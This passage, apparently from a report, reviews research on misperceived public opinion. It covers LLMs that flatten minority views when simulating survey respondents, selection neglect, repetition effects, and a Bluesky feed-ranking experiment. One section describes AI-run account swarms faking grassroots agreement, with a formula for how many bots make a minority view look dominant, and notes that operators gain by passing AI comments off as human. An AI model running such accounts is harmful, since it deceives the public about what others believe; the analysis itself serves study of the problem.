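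In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), Li, Li and Qiu tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 on questions about abortion and unauthorised immigrants from a large American election survey. They described 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion to the models and compared the answers with those of real people who fitted each description. The models gave too many typical answers and too few unusual ones.

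The researchers suggest a reason that does not depend on biased training data. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of a group that holds opinion *i*, and *q*ᵢ the probability that the model gives that opinion. The chance that the model's answer matches a randomly chosen member is

match rate = Σ *p*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ

This cannot exceed the largest *p*ᵢ, and equals it only if the model always gives the most common answer. If 70% of households want speed bumps, a model that always answers yes matches a random household 70% of the time. A model that answers yes 70% of the time matches only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. The second model scores lower even though it reproduces the street's split of opinion exactly. A poll of the first model would show unanimous support.

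The survey data show the same effect. On abortion, always giving each group's most common answer would have matched 56% of people, and reproducing each group's true spread of opinion would have matched 44%. GPT-4 matched 49%. On immigration, all four models matched 55%, compared with 45% for the true spread. So high accuracy can be a sign that minority views have disappeared from a model's answers.

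The argument does not apply to every kind of training. Models first learn to predict text under a different rule, which rewards the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer. The best strategy under that rule is to set each *q*ᵢ equal to *p*ᵢ, which preserves minority answers. If Li and colleagues are right, those answers must be lost through later training that rewards single correct or popular answers, or through software that always selects the most likely one. They offer their argument as a probable explanation and do not test it against the alternative that the training data were skewed.

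Adding detail to the descriptions did not make the models' answers more stable. When GPT-4 and the largest Llama model received zero to three personal details, the leading answer on abortion was that a woman should always be able to obtain one. When the researchers added religion and combined all the groups, the leading answer changed to allowing abortion by law only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. In a real survey, dividing the same people into different groups does not change the total.

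Models can also exaggerate or understate the differences between groups. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) asked models to answer as a man or as a woman and rate how much harm various claims might do. Three versions of GPT-3.5 exaggerated the differences between men and women, and gave the two different ratings even on a set of trivial claims such as "A circle is round." GPT-4, Llama 3, Mistral Large and Titan tended to understate the differences. On abortion, for example, real women expressed more concern than real men, but GPT-4 gave nearly identical ratings for both.

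The researchers asked the models for a neutral or average view, which should have fallen between the simulated views of men and women. It did so in only a fifth of 64 combinations of model, topic and wording. In each of the rest, at least one of the three simulated opinions must have been wrong. Updates also changed the models' answers. When GPT-3.5 answered as a man, its ratings of claims about Black Americans moved by about two points between June and November 2023, although the question stayed the same. A user who noticed such a shift could easily mistake it for a change in public opinion.

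Newer models have not removed the problem. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs, before and after the participants read three Reddit comments on each topic. They then gave each model a description of each participant's background and personality and had it play that person.

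When the models were also given a participant's starting position, five of the six showed no overall bias in predicting the final one. Individual predictions were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 of a step on the five-step scale. When the models had to infer the starting position, all six failed to reproduce the spread of opinion, placing too many people in the neutral category and too few at the extremes. Their predictions of the final positions were also biased. Details of participants' background and personality did little to improve the models' predictions and hardly predicted how participants actually changed their minds. Within a model family, larger models usually had smaller errors, but newer and more capable models were not always more accurate than older ones.

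Too many neutral answers can mislead people even when the average is right. Suppose 40 households strongly want the speed bumps, 40 strongly oppose them and 20 don't mind. A model that reports 15, 15 and 70 gets the average right, but a councillor who relied on it would wrongly expect little conflict. Röttger and colleagues found the opposite error in writing aids, which made people's stated opinions seem more extreme. The direction of an AI's error therefore depends on whether it is editing an opinion somebody has stated or guessing the opinion of somebody it has little information about.

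### When correction has worked

In the clearest successes, the correct answer was already known. Proma and colleagues told their bot which statements were true. In the Reddit study, people who learned the measured share of toxic accounts judged other users more accurately, and the Princeton discussions that reduced drinking showed students evidence of their own misjudgement. A chatbot could do the same by looking up a good survey. Where no survey exists, gathering real opinions would work better than imitating them. Systems that summarise people's comments or rank feeds for balance start from real opinions, though they can distort them in other ways.

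An imperfect figure can still help if the original error is large. Suppose a person gives weight *w* to the AI's figure:

new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × AI's figure

The new estimate is always closer to the truth if the AI's error is smaller than the person's own. For example, 69% of people would pay for climate action. If an AI answers 62% and people give its answer half the weight, someone who thought the figure was 43% moves to 52.5%, while someone who thought it was 66% moves to 64%, slightly further from the truth. This fits the pattern that Powdthavee and Geiger report from earlier research, where corrections tend to have the most effect when people's estimates are furthest from the truth, although the results are mixed.

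The correction also has to last. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the effect of a conversation of a few messages had mostly worn off within a month or two, while the Princeton students still reported drinking less four to six months after one group discussion. The outcomes are too different to compare directly, but the students learned about the misjudgement alongside the peers they had misjudged and could see that those peers had learned it too, which is not possible in a private chat. Kim and colleagues expect that lasting change would take repeated conversations, which they did not test.

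## Do people allow for an unrepresentative sample?

A skewed feed misleads only readers who correct for it too little. Hecht and colleagues found that people give online contacts less weight than offline ones, which suggests that readers make some correction. Laboratory experiments can test whether they correct enough, because the researchers know what each participant saw and what the right correction would have been.

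### Playing on a network with a map

Jackson's theory says that people overestimate an activity when they treat their well-connected friends as typical. Charness, Feri and colleagues (2026), in *The friendship paradox*, tested this on 320 people, with Jackson as one of the team. Each participant took a position in a network of 20 players and had between one and four links to others. In every round, each player chose a number from 0 to 30 and earned

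payoff = 30 − |own number − (average of the other 19 numbers + reference value)/2|

A player's payoff is *u* = 30 − |*x* − ½(*m* + θ)|, where *x* is the player's number, *m* is the average of the other 19 players' numbers, and θ = 10(*d* − 1) is the reference value for a player with *d* links. The best choice is the midpoint between the others' average and the reference value. A player with two links, whose reference value is 10, should choose 12 if the others average 14.

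Better-connected players have higher reference values, so they choose higher numbers. Because of the friendship paradox, anyone who assumes their neighbours are typical will expect too high an average and choose too high a number.

Half the participants saw what their direct neighbours had chosen in the previous round, and the other half saw what all 19 other players had chosen. Everybody had a map of the network, knew the payoff rule and could use a calculator. They played 30 rounds in three phases of ten. The table gives the average numbers chosen in the first and last phases.

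| Links | First phase: saw neighbours | First phase: saw everyone | Difference | Last phase: saw neighbours | Last phase: saw everyone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.71 | 7.46 | 1.25 | 8.82 | 7.02 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 13.77 | 12.05 | 1.72 | 13.37 | 11.83 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 18.23 | 16.55 | 1.68 | 18.64 | 16.92 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 23.09 | 21.25 | 1.84 | 23.57 | 22.05 | 1.52 |

Across all three phases, the differences ranged from 0.5 to 2.1 points, all in the direction the theory predicts. Players in the same session influence one another, so the experiment provides only eight independent observations for each treatment. Six of the 12 differences are significant at the usual 5% level, and 11 at the 10% level.

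Players' choices also indicate roughly what average they expected. Because the best choice is a midpoint, choosing one point too high implies expecting an average two points too high. In the first phase, players who saw only their neighbours chose 1.09 points too high, as if they expected the average to be about 2.2 points higher than it was. Their neighbours' average was about 2.4 points too high, so they had corrected for only about a tenth of the bias. Charness and colleagues calculated that players' estimates would have been only about 0.2 points too high if they had assumed that each unseen player chose the same number as visible neighbours with as many links.

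Players did not improve with experience. After ten rounds, the researchers moved half the players to positions with a different number of links, and after another ten they moved them back. Before the first move, these players chose numbers 1.15 points above the best response to that corrected estimate. The gap was 0.88 points after they moved, a change that could be due to chance, and 0.98 after they returned. Players who kept their positions but gained new neighbours did not improve either.

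The players had only a modest financial incentive to work harder at correcting for an unrepresentative sample. Those who saw only their neighbours earned at most 2.3 points (about €1.50) a round less than those who saw everyone, and only one round counted for payment. Players who did better on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers came closer to the corrected choice.

An earlier experiment by the same team used a simpler network and got a different result. Three players in each group of nine had four links, and the other six had one link each, to one of those three. When players knew this layout, those who saw only their neighbours did not choose significantly higher numbers than those who saw everyone. If everyone took their neighbours as typical, the theory predicts that players with one link would choose 12, but these players chose 7.6 on average. People can apparently correct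 for a skewed sample when correcting is easy enough. When the researchers withheld the layout and the other players' payoff rules, the best-connected players did choose significantly higher numbers.

Charness and colleagues expect social media users to correct even less than the players did, because users have no map of the network. That is plausible, but users also have information that the players lacked. Someone judging how many people support a carbon tax can draw on polls, past elections and conversations with relatives, while the players knew only what the screen showed them about the others. Political readers may also want their own side to be larger, a motive that players choosing numbers for money did not have. The researchers never asked players what average they expected, because the question might have prompted them to think about whether their neighbours were typical. The payoff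 rule guaranteed that well-connected players would behave differently, so the experiment cannot show how often well-connected people hold unusual opinions.

### Numbers that never come to mind

Economists call a failure to allow for how a sample was chosen *selection neglect*. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) studied it without a network. A computer drew six numbers, each of them 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

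In one task, most participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so each had an expected value of 70, and the best estimate of the average of all six was (520 + 140)/6 = 110. The 74 people who had to work this out answered 119 on average. A control group of 38 people, who were shown two 70s in place of the hidden numbers, answered 110 on average.

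Enke described each answer as a mixture:

answer = (1 − χ) × correct estimate + χ × average of the visible numbers

χ is 0 for someone who corrects fully and 1 for someone who ignores the hidden numbers. Across eight tasks, χ was 0.4 to 0.6 higher among people who faced the selection problem than in the control group. People therefore corrected for about half of the bias on average, but few individuals consistently corrected by that much. About half of participants used a stable method, and 87% of those who did either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers.

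Researchers who look only at average estimates of public opinion can miss differences in how much readers correct for an unrepresentative sample. In the earlier example, 5% of people held a view, but a feed made it look like 34.5%. If half of readers corrected fully and half didn't correct at all, the average estimate would be about 20%, even though half of readers would estimate 5% and the other half 34.5%.

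Many participants seem not to have thought about the hidden numbers. Even when Enke hid numbers at random, leaving no slant to correct, many people averaged only the visible ones. A one-line hint to pay attention to the hidden numbers reduced average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3, but practice with feedback made no difference. Neglect increased when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though every hidden number was 70. A feed gives readers much more to process than four numbers, and seldom reminds them of the people who didn't post.

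### One voice heard three times

Readers may also overestimate support for an opinion because one person keeps repeating it. They could avoid this by counting people instead of posts. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) gave 177 students comments that supposedly came from a focus group of New Jersey homeowners. All the comments supported preserving open land. The students then estimated how many of the state's homeowners agreed.

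Students who read one comment, from a man called Jim, put support at 57% on average. Three comments from three people raised the estimate to 72%, and three comments from Jim raised it to 66%. Jim's repetition therefore had about 60% of the effect of two additional supporters. On a seven-point rating of homeowners' support, the figure was 40%. In a smaller experiment about whom Napster should hire as chief executive, three comments from one employee affected estimates of staff opinion almost as much as comments from three employees.

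Weaver and colleagues report that one person's repetition was on average 90% as influential as three people's agreement. This figure seems to compare the raw estimates (66% for repetition is about 91% of the 72% for agreement) and so overstates the effect of repetition, because students who read a single comment already guessed 57%.

Even obvious duplicates had some effect. In another experiment, 305 students read an email from a member of an invented Belgian party. Some also saw two identical copies further down the page, as if the email program had malfunctioned. The copies raised the average estimate of support within the party from 38% to 44%. The result was similar among the 271 students who correctly reported that the copies were identical and came from one person. Weaver and colleagues propose that repetition makes an opinion feel familiar, and that people take familiarity as a sign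 that the opinion is common.

Knowing a group's views offers some protection against the effect of repetition. Repeating an opinion raised estimates of its support from 43% to 63% when it came from the invented party, but not when it came from a Republican and concerned abortion, where students already had an idea of the party's position. The protection may not last. Princeton students knew that campus opinion was against opening professional schools, and one student's repeated support for the idea did not affect estimates made immediately afterwards. Another group read an unrelated article for about five minutes before giving their estimates. They rated campus support at 4.37 out of 7 if they had read three comments from the student, and 3.55 if they had read only one. This is a single result from small groups, but it is relevant to feeds because people often judge public opinion some time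 after reading posts.

These experiments measured people's estimates of what others believe, and repetition may have less effect on people's own views. Weaver and colleagues describe a 1981 study by Harkins and Petty in which three arguments from one student were no more persuasive than a single argument. An experiment that measured only persuasion could therefore miss the effect of repetition on these estimates.

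### Four articles and one expert

Several people may also repeat what they learned from a single source. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments on this, each with 240 people. In the first, participants read made-up news articles about the Japanese economy. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

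Citing four experts raised agreement by 15 points compared with the third group. Citing one expert four times raised it by 13, which was not significantly different. Participants had generally noticed which experts the articles cited. Results were similar when student essays replaced the news articles, with increases of 12 and 11 points. In another experiment, half the participants said beforehand that separate sources would be more believable than a shared one. Even among them, the 6-point difference between four experts and one was not significant, although the groups were small.

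People did discount a shared source when judging whether a bear had been seen at a school. Several witnesses raised agreement by 23 points, but several articles about one witness raised it by only 4. Most people understand that repeating a witness's story doesn't add another witness. But with an economic forecast, they may reasonably assume that four journalists chose the same expert because that expert was especially good.

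Yousif and colleagues measured participants' own views, so their results do not directly show how people estimate the views of others. If four people support a tax because they read the same economist, their support is little more evidence that the tax is wise than the support of one of them would be. But they are still four supporters, and a reader estimating the tax's popularity should count them all.

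The same distinction applies to AI. If four people ask one chatbot to write posts supporting a tax they already favour, readers are right to count four supporters, but wrong to treat the shared arguments as four independent judgements or the shared enthusiasm as a measure of how strongly each person feels. Yousif and colleagues' articles showed the expert's name formatted to look like a link, but posts written with the same model may show no sign of their common origin.

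### AI accounts that simulate agreement

Counting accounts fails altogether if some of them don't belong to people. Suppose *n* real people post about an issue and a share *s* of them hold some view. Someone then adds *b* AI-run accounts that all express it. If every account posts equally often,

apparent share = (*s* × *n* + *b*)/(*n* + *b*)

This exceeds one half when *b* is greater than *n*(1 − 2*s*). A view held by 40% of 100 real posters would need more than 20 such accounts to look like the majority view, and one held by 10% would need more than 80. If readers spotted and ignored half the AI accounts, the operator could still achieve the same effect by running twice as many.

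*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) warns that coordinated "swarms" of AI accounts could create an appearance of grassroots agreement. Its experiment varied the proportion of AI agents in groups of people. The agents were not assigned to mediate, but their presence changed how strongly the group agreed, what it agreed on and how far members felt the result was their own. These effects did not simply increase with the number of agents. An outsider might not be able to distinguish such a consensus from one people had reached alone.

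Evidence is mixed on whether labels lead people to discount AI messages. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment with political messages that were labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written or left unlabelled. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, yet the AI label did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had.

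Labels affect how much people trust content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people rated content as less accurate when it was labelled as AI-generated, but that the labels had only limited effects otherwise. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) strongly preferred comments labelled as written by a human, with or without AI help, and often described AI comments as less trustworthy. They were also more susceptible to flawed reasoning in comments with the labels they preferred, so an operator could gain by presenting AI comments as human ones.

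People can be persuaded by an argument they know came from an AI without counting the AI as a member of the public, so measures of persuasion and trust cannot show whether people count AI comments when they estimate public opinion. Testing that would require showing people a mixture of labelled AI comments and human ones and asking how many people they think hold each view. The nearest evidence is Weaver and colleagues' email experiment, in which copies raised estimates even among students who knew the emails were copies. If familiarity works the same way with AI comments, labelling them would not fully cancel their effect.

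Honest labelling also depends on the operator's cooperation, and people may be less suspicious of an unlabelled bot. In Vuk and colleagues' second experiment, every version of the bot made the discussion seem significantly less representative except the one that posed as an ordinary participant without an AI label. However, the difference between that version and the labelled one could be due to chance.

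## Do feed rankings change what users think others accept?

In laboratory experiments, people shown an unrepresentative sample only partly corrected for it. If they read real feeds the same way, changing a platform's ranking should change what its users think others accept. Few experiments on real feeds have tested this, because most measured only people's own political attitudes.

The main exception is an experiment on Bluesky, a social platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks spanning the US presidential election of November 2024. Participants agreed to log in twice a day, to like, share or write something at least three times a week,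 and to answer a weekly survey. Of the 1,834 who opened their assigned feed, 1,475 took part long enough to be included in the analysis.

### How the three feeds ranked posts

The *chronological feed* put the newest posts first. The *engagement feed* started with the posts that had the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week, then picked those most similar to posts the user had liked. The *redesigned feed* used the same engagement ranking, but moved political posts up if they were probably constructive and down if they were probably toxic or their author had posted more than five times in 24 hours.

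The adjustment was gentle, at least in the pilot. There, the score of a post was

score = ln(likes) × (0.965 × *T* + 1.02 × *C*)/(*T* + *C*)

where *T* is the probability that a post is toxic and *C* the probability that it is constructive. Take one post with *T* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.1, and another with the two numbers reversed. If the toxic post has 1,000 likes, the constructive one needs about 740 to tie with it. Among the 250 top posts in the pilot, this formula reduced the toxic share from 4.3% to 2.8%, a difference of about four posts. Across Bluesky as a whole, the share was 2.9%. The main experiment used a simpler weighted sum, with an extra penalty for the most prolific accounts.

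Brady and colleagues first called this feed "representative". In the referees' reports, which *Nature* published with the team's replies, one referee remarked that representative posts could be had by picking posts at random. The team answered that a feed can represent either a platform's posts or its people, which differ because a few accounts write so much. They wanted to represent people, and they feared that random posts would bore users. They eventually renamed the ranking "diversified extremity". The distinction between posts and people affects how to read the results, because the surveys asked what percentage of *posts* were of a given kind. A chronological feed should be the better guide to that percentage.

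### What the feeds showed

To find out what people were posting, the researchers sampled about 100,000 posts a day from everything published on Bluesky, about six million in all. They used Google's Perspective classifier to identify toxic posts, meaning those rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and GPT-4o mini to identify political ones. They built their own classifiers for posts about social groups, morality and emotion. When two of the researchers checked these by hand, the one for social groups was right only 62% of the time, so they replaced it with a language model that was right 80% of the time.

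Nearly a quarter of all posts were political and 6% were toxic, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an account from the business school where several of the researchers work. The chronological feed came close to these shares. The engagement feed contained more political, toxic, moral and emotional content, and after the election its users saw 57.3% more political posts than users of the chronological feed. The redesigned feed was generally more representative than the engagement feed but less so than the chronological feed.

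Most of the extra toxicity came from strangers. When toxicity peaked, 15.8% of the posts shown because they were popular across Bluesky were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from a user's own network. This fits the argument that ranking gives people a user never chose to follow more weight in what the user sees.

One referee objected that this part of the study only checked whether the redesign worked, since a feed that penalises toxic posts will contain fewer of them. The researchers replied that moral or emotional posts need not be toxic, so the redesign was not guaranteed to reduce them. This answers the objection for moral and emotional content, but not for toxicity. Kellogg Insight describes the redesign as only turning down the loudest accounts, without any decision about content, but the scoring rule penalised toxic political posts directly.

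As a side effect of the rule, the redesigned feed, which was built to promote constructive content, contained slightly less of it than the engagement feed. The most prolific accounts wrote many of both the constructive and the toxic posts, so moving those accounts down removed both. About a tenth of the posts classified as constructive also expressed outrage, which the engagement feed amplified.

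### Estimates of what people post

Every week, participants estimated a descriptive norm, the percentage of posts on Bluesky that were political, toxic, emotional or favourable to one party. The table shows the errors in their estimates (perception gaps) before the election, in percentage points, adjusted for how often people logged in. An asterisk marks a change significant at the 5% level.

| Kind of post | Error with chronological feed | Change with engagement feed | Change with redesigned feed |
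|---|---|---|---|
| Political | +36.6 | −3.3* | −3.4* |
| Toxic | +32.8 | −3.8* | −2.3 |
| Favourable to Democrats | +9.5 | −1.4 | −2.7* |
| Emotional | −11.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 |

The errors are far larger than any effect of the ranking. If nearly a quarter of posts were political, users of the chronological feed must have guessed around 60%. The engagement feed cannot explain such a high guess. Even 57.3% more political posts would raise their share from a quarter to only about 39%, so somebody who took that feed for a perfect sample would still have guessed well below 60%.

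Part of the error probably comes from the wording, since the survey asked about "moral or political topics", which covers more than politics. Another part looks like the rescaling that Landy and colleagues describe. With a weight of 0.4, their formula turns a true share of 6% into 25%. Users of the chronological feed guessed between 33% and 39% for toxic posts. These figures fit the sceptics' view that people would misjudge one another badly with any feed.

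Users of the engagement feed gave lower estimates of political and toxic content than users of the chronological feed, although they saw more of both. The researchers had predicted higher estimates, and the result fits poorly with the view that AI distorts these perceptions. After the election, none of the differences between the two feeds was significant.

For these estimates, the engagement feed brought its users slightly closer to the true share. The accuracy score is the estimate minus the true share, so when people start from an error of +33, a lower score means they overestimate less. Brady and colleagues, however, describe the earlier differences as a loss of accuracy, and Kellogg Insight also reports that users of the engagement feed perceived norms less accurately.

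Nobody has established why, but an analysis of hashtags suggests one possible reason. The most common hashtags in political posts on the engagement and redesigned feeds came from Bluesky's early communities of artists and readers, while those on the chronological feed followed the news. Users may have judged the platform by its general character rather than by the number of political posts.

The question was also slightly unclear. After a referee objected that "your Bluesky social network" might mean the posts in a person's own feed, the researchers changed the wording to ask about Bluesky as a whole. But the labels on the scale for toxic content still ran from "I never see" to "all I see". If participants answered about their own feeds, the result is even stranger, because the engagement feed did contain more toxic posts.

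### Estimates of what people accept

The study also measured an injunctive norm, whether people approve of posting toxic political content. The first version of the plan used a single question about how appropriate such posts were. A referee pointed out that people might answer with their own opinion or their guess at other people's, and that without a true value for comparison, nobody could tell a misperception from a correct belief.

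The team therefore asked participants two questions, each answered on a scale from −50 (very inappropriate) to 50 (very appropriate). The first was how appropriate other people on Bluesky would find it if the participant posted toxic political content. The second was how appropriate the participant found it when others posted such content. The perception gap is the average answer to the first question minus the average answer to the second.

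Before the election, users of the chronological feed were close to accurate, overestimating their peers' tolerance of toxic posts by about 2 points. Users of the redesigned feed were almost exactly right, while users of the engagement feed underestimated their peers' tolerance by about 3 points. The 5.2-point difference between the engagement and chronological feeds hardly changed after the election.

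The researchers expected the opposite. Brady suggested to Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often come with angry replies. Users who see a lot of fighting may conclude that the community disapproves of toxicity. This is plausible, but it explains only half the pattern. Someone who notices more fights should also think that toxic posts are more common, but users of the engagement feed thought they were less common.

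The participants' own answers suggest another explanation. People on the engagement feed also personally found toxic posts 4.2 points less acceptable than people on the chronological feed did. They may have grown tired of such posts and assumed that everyone else felt the same, which would be ordinary false consensus. They could also have come to disapprove of the posts because they thought others did.

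Either way, the size of the misperception depends on whose views count as the truth. The study used the average across all participants, whichever feed they had. But if each group is compared with its own members' views, most of the difference disappears:

−5.2 − (−4.2) = −1.0

If everybody on a platform had an engagement feed, the second comparison would be the relevant one, because everybody would have become a little less tolerant. Most of the new estimate would then be correct. A referee had warned that a feed might change the real norm along with people's perception of it. In response, Brady and colleagues measured both every week, which makes the calculation possible.

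Adjusting for the answers people gave before the experiment reduces the 5.2-point difference to between 3.6 and 4.2 points, so some of it may have been there from the start. Another limitation is that the "true" norm is the opinion of people who volunteered for a study, not of a random sample of Bluesky users.

The redesigned feed brought estimates closer to the truth on this one measure. Compared with the engagement feed, it made people think others found toxic posts more acceptable, by 3.4 points before the election, and made them find those posts more acceptable themselves, by 3.9 points. It did not significantly improve any estimate of how common different kinds of post were. The result was no better among users whose feeds had lost the most divisive content, but the gap between them and the users whose feeds had lost the least was only about 2.5 percentage points of what they saw.

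### Perceived animosity and users' own behaviour

One result does fit the original prediction. Participants rated how their own party and the other party felt about each other, and those with the engagement feed perceived more dislike than those with the chronological feed. This is compatible with the finding on toxic posts, because someone who sees constant quarrels could conclude both that the parties hate each other and that most people want the quarrels to stop.

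According to Kellogg Insight, these users *overestimated* animosity. But the experiment compared ratings only between feeds, not with a measured true value, so it shows that these users perceived more dislike, not that they overestimated it.

Users' own behaviour changed little. The main analysis showed no reliable differences between the feeds in whether people liked, shared, commented on or wrote posts of each kind. In a second set of models, users of the engagement feed engaged slightly less with toxic posts than users of the chronological feed, by 1.6 percentage points. Hardly anyone engaged with toxic or divisive posts, which fits the earlier evidence that a small minority produces most of this material.

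At a referee's request, the researchers calculated how large an effect they could exclude. For most kinds of content, they could rule out that a feed had cut engagement by more than roughly 50% to 70% or increased it by more than 100% to 175%. The study would therefore not have detected a feed that made people 50% more likely to share moral outrage.

People also logged in about equally often whichever feed they had, which the researchers take as a sign that platforms could reduce divisive content without losing activity. But participants had agreed to log in twice a day, so the experiment was a poor test of whether they would have gradually stopped using the platform. The evidence on enjoyment is more useful. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the redesign did not harm users' overall experience,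 and Brady told Kellogg Insight that people enjoyed the platform more with the redesigned feed than with the engagement feed.

### Experiments that measured attitudes

The best-known experiments on feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for some users. In related experiments, researchers removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources. Each intervention changed what people saw but had little or no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

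These studies focused on what users themselves thought, felt and did. One referee for Brady and colleagues said the Bluesky experiment differed from such earlier work by focusing on what people believe others believe. Another noted that people spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram when they had the chronological feed. Those users saw fewer posts as well as a different mix, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the ranking.

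On X, Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect on attitudes. Without the company's help, they used a browser extension that reordered posts as the page loaded but deleted none. A language model identified posts containing calls for political violence, attacks on democratic norms or extreme hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved them down the feed, as TechRepublic's *New Algorithmic Tool Shows Social Media Polarization Isn’t Inevitable* explains. The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X in the weeks after Donald Trump survived an assassination attempt and Joe Biden withdrew from the race, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*. Small changes in how much hostile content people saw altered their feelings towards the opposing party within days, Beckwith reports in a summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

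That outcome is again an attitude. A Democrat who feels warmer towards Republicans may now think Republicans are less hostile, or may just be less angry after a calmer week online. The published feeling scores cannot show which explanation is right.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and longer. Its researchers also used a browser extension and randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five alternative rankings. The rankings changed what people saw on three platforms at once for six months around the 2024 election. On average, they reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is three quarters of a point on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation is 25 points. This main result, too, concerns people's own feelings, not their estimates of what others feel.

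### Ranking for common ground or for accuracy

Some researchers want to replace engagement-based ranking with *bridging-based ranking*, which favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. One simple version multiplies a post's approval rates in two camps. A post liked by 90% of one camp and 10% of the other scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while a post liked by half of each camp scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the camps are the same size, both posts get the same number of likes, so a ranking that only counts likes would score them equally.

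Jason Burton and colleagues compared random, engagement-based, bridging-based and "intelligence-based" ranking, the last of which aims to make a group's beliefs more accurate. The alternatives to engagement-based ranking can help people form more accurate and less polarised beliefs, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. Burton concludes that engagement is not the only workable model for social media. The team also says regulation may be necessary, since platforms may hesitate to adopt rankings that could reduce their income.

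Like Proma and colleagues' test of a personalised bot, this experiment measured participants' own beliefs. Bridging could even make their estimates of public opinion less accurate. Suppose 45% of a town wants a bypass, 45% wants no new road, and 10% wants a narrower road that both camps could tolerate. A bridging feed would favour posts about the narrower road. Its readers would learn what compromise might work, but they could easily conclude that far more than 10% of the town prefers it. A random feed would be duller but show more accurately how many people want each option, provided that the people who post resemble those who don't.

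### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between these experiments is statistical. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect in a single survey that compares two groups of *n* people, the effect must be at least about

2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations

With roughly 490 people per feed, a simple comparison between two feeds in the Bluesky experiment could reliably detect an effect of about 0.18 standard deviations or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.03 would take about 17,400 people per group. Weekly surveys and adjustments for earlier answers reduce the number needed, but not enough for a study of this size to be informative about effects that small. A referee raised this objection before the experiment began, citing a study of 17,635 people that had found effects of 0.03 to 0.06. Brady and colleagues responded by making hostility towards the other party a secondary outcome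 and concentrating on perceptions.

Another referee was concerned about that choice, arguing that perceptions are easier to shift than votes or conduct, and that participants asked about them are more likely to tell researchers what they want to hear. The team kept its description of the feeds vague to reduce this risk. Several results contradicted the researchers' predictions, so a desire to please is unlikely to explain them.

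The strength of the treatment also varied. Piccardi and colleagues directly targeted the most hostile posts, at an unusually tense moment. The redesigned Bluesky feed made a milder change, and only to political posts. Browser extensions also don't reach the apps on people's phones. The tool used on X worked only in browsers, as Makin notes in *Scientific American*. Someone who has a calmer feed on a computer may still see the ordinary one on their phone. Longer experiments give effects more time to build up, but they also give news, campaigns and friends more time to outweigh them, so six months of treatment won't necessarily produce a larger effect than a week.

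Platforms also differ. Bluesky leans left, and its daily activity grew more than tenfold around the time of the experiment as people left X. Accounts that joined after the start of September 2024 expressed somewhat more outrage than older ones, so the norms participants were trying to judge may have been changing during the experiment. The researchers also wrote their own engagement ranking based on what Twitter had published about its system, while the Facebook and Instagram studies tested the companies' actual rankings.

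The choice of outcome probably matters most. The standard error for perceived acceptance of toxic posts implies a standard deviation of about 24 points, so the 5.2-point difference is an effect of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. This is about seven times the average effect on hostility in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Participants' own tolerance of toxic posts moved almost as much, so the result doesn't show that feeds change what people think of others more than what they think themselves. The extremity of their views on abortion, gun control and four other issues moved by about a point or less, with no significant differences. Participants saw conduct on Bluesky every day and had perhaps seldom thought about it, whereas they had years of other evidence and a settled opinion on abortion. If that is the reason, a feed should have most influence on what people think is normal on the platform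 itself, and less on what they think their country believes. No experiment described here asked participants to estimate public support for a policy, so whether feeds change those estimates remains untested in the field.

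## Do AI summaries of public comment mislead their readers?

A feed shows people at least some of what others wrote, but a summary condenses the comments into a few sentences, and readers may never open the originals. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews, which the company began testing in 2023. These summaries open with "Customers say", so they explicitly report what other people think. A summariser works from real comments, so its accuracy is easier to check than that of a chatbot asked about public opinion in general.

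Such a summary can mislead because it doesn't match the comments, or because readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. It can also match the comments perfectly and still mislead if the commenters are unlike everyone else. Using each term for a share in favour, a reader's total error is

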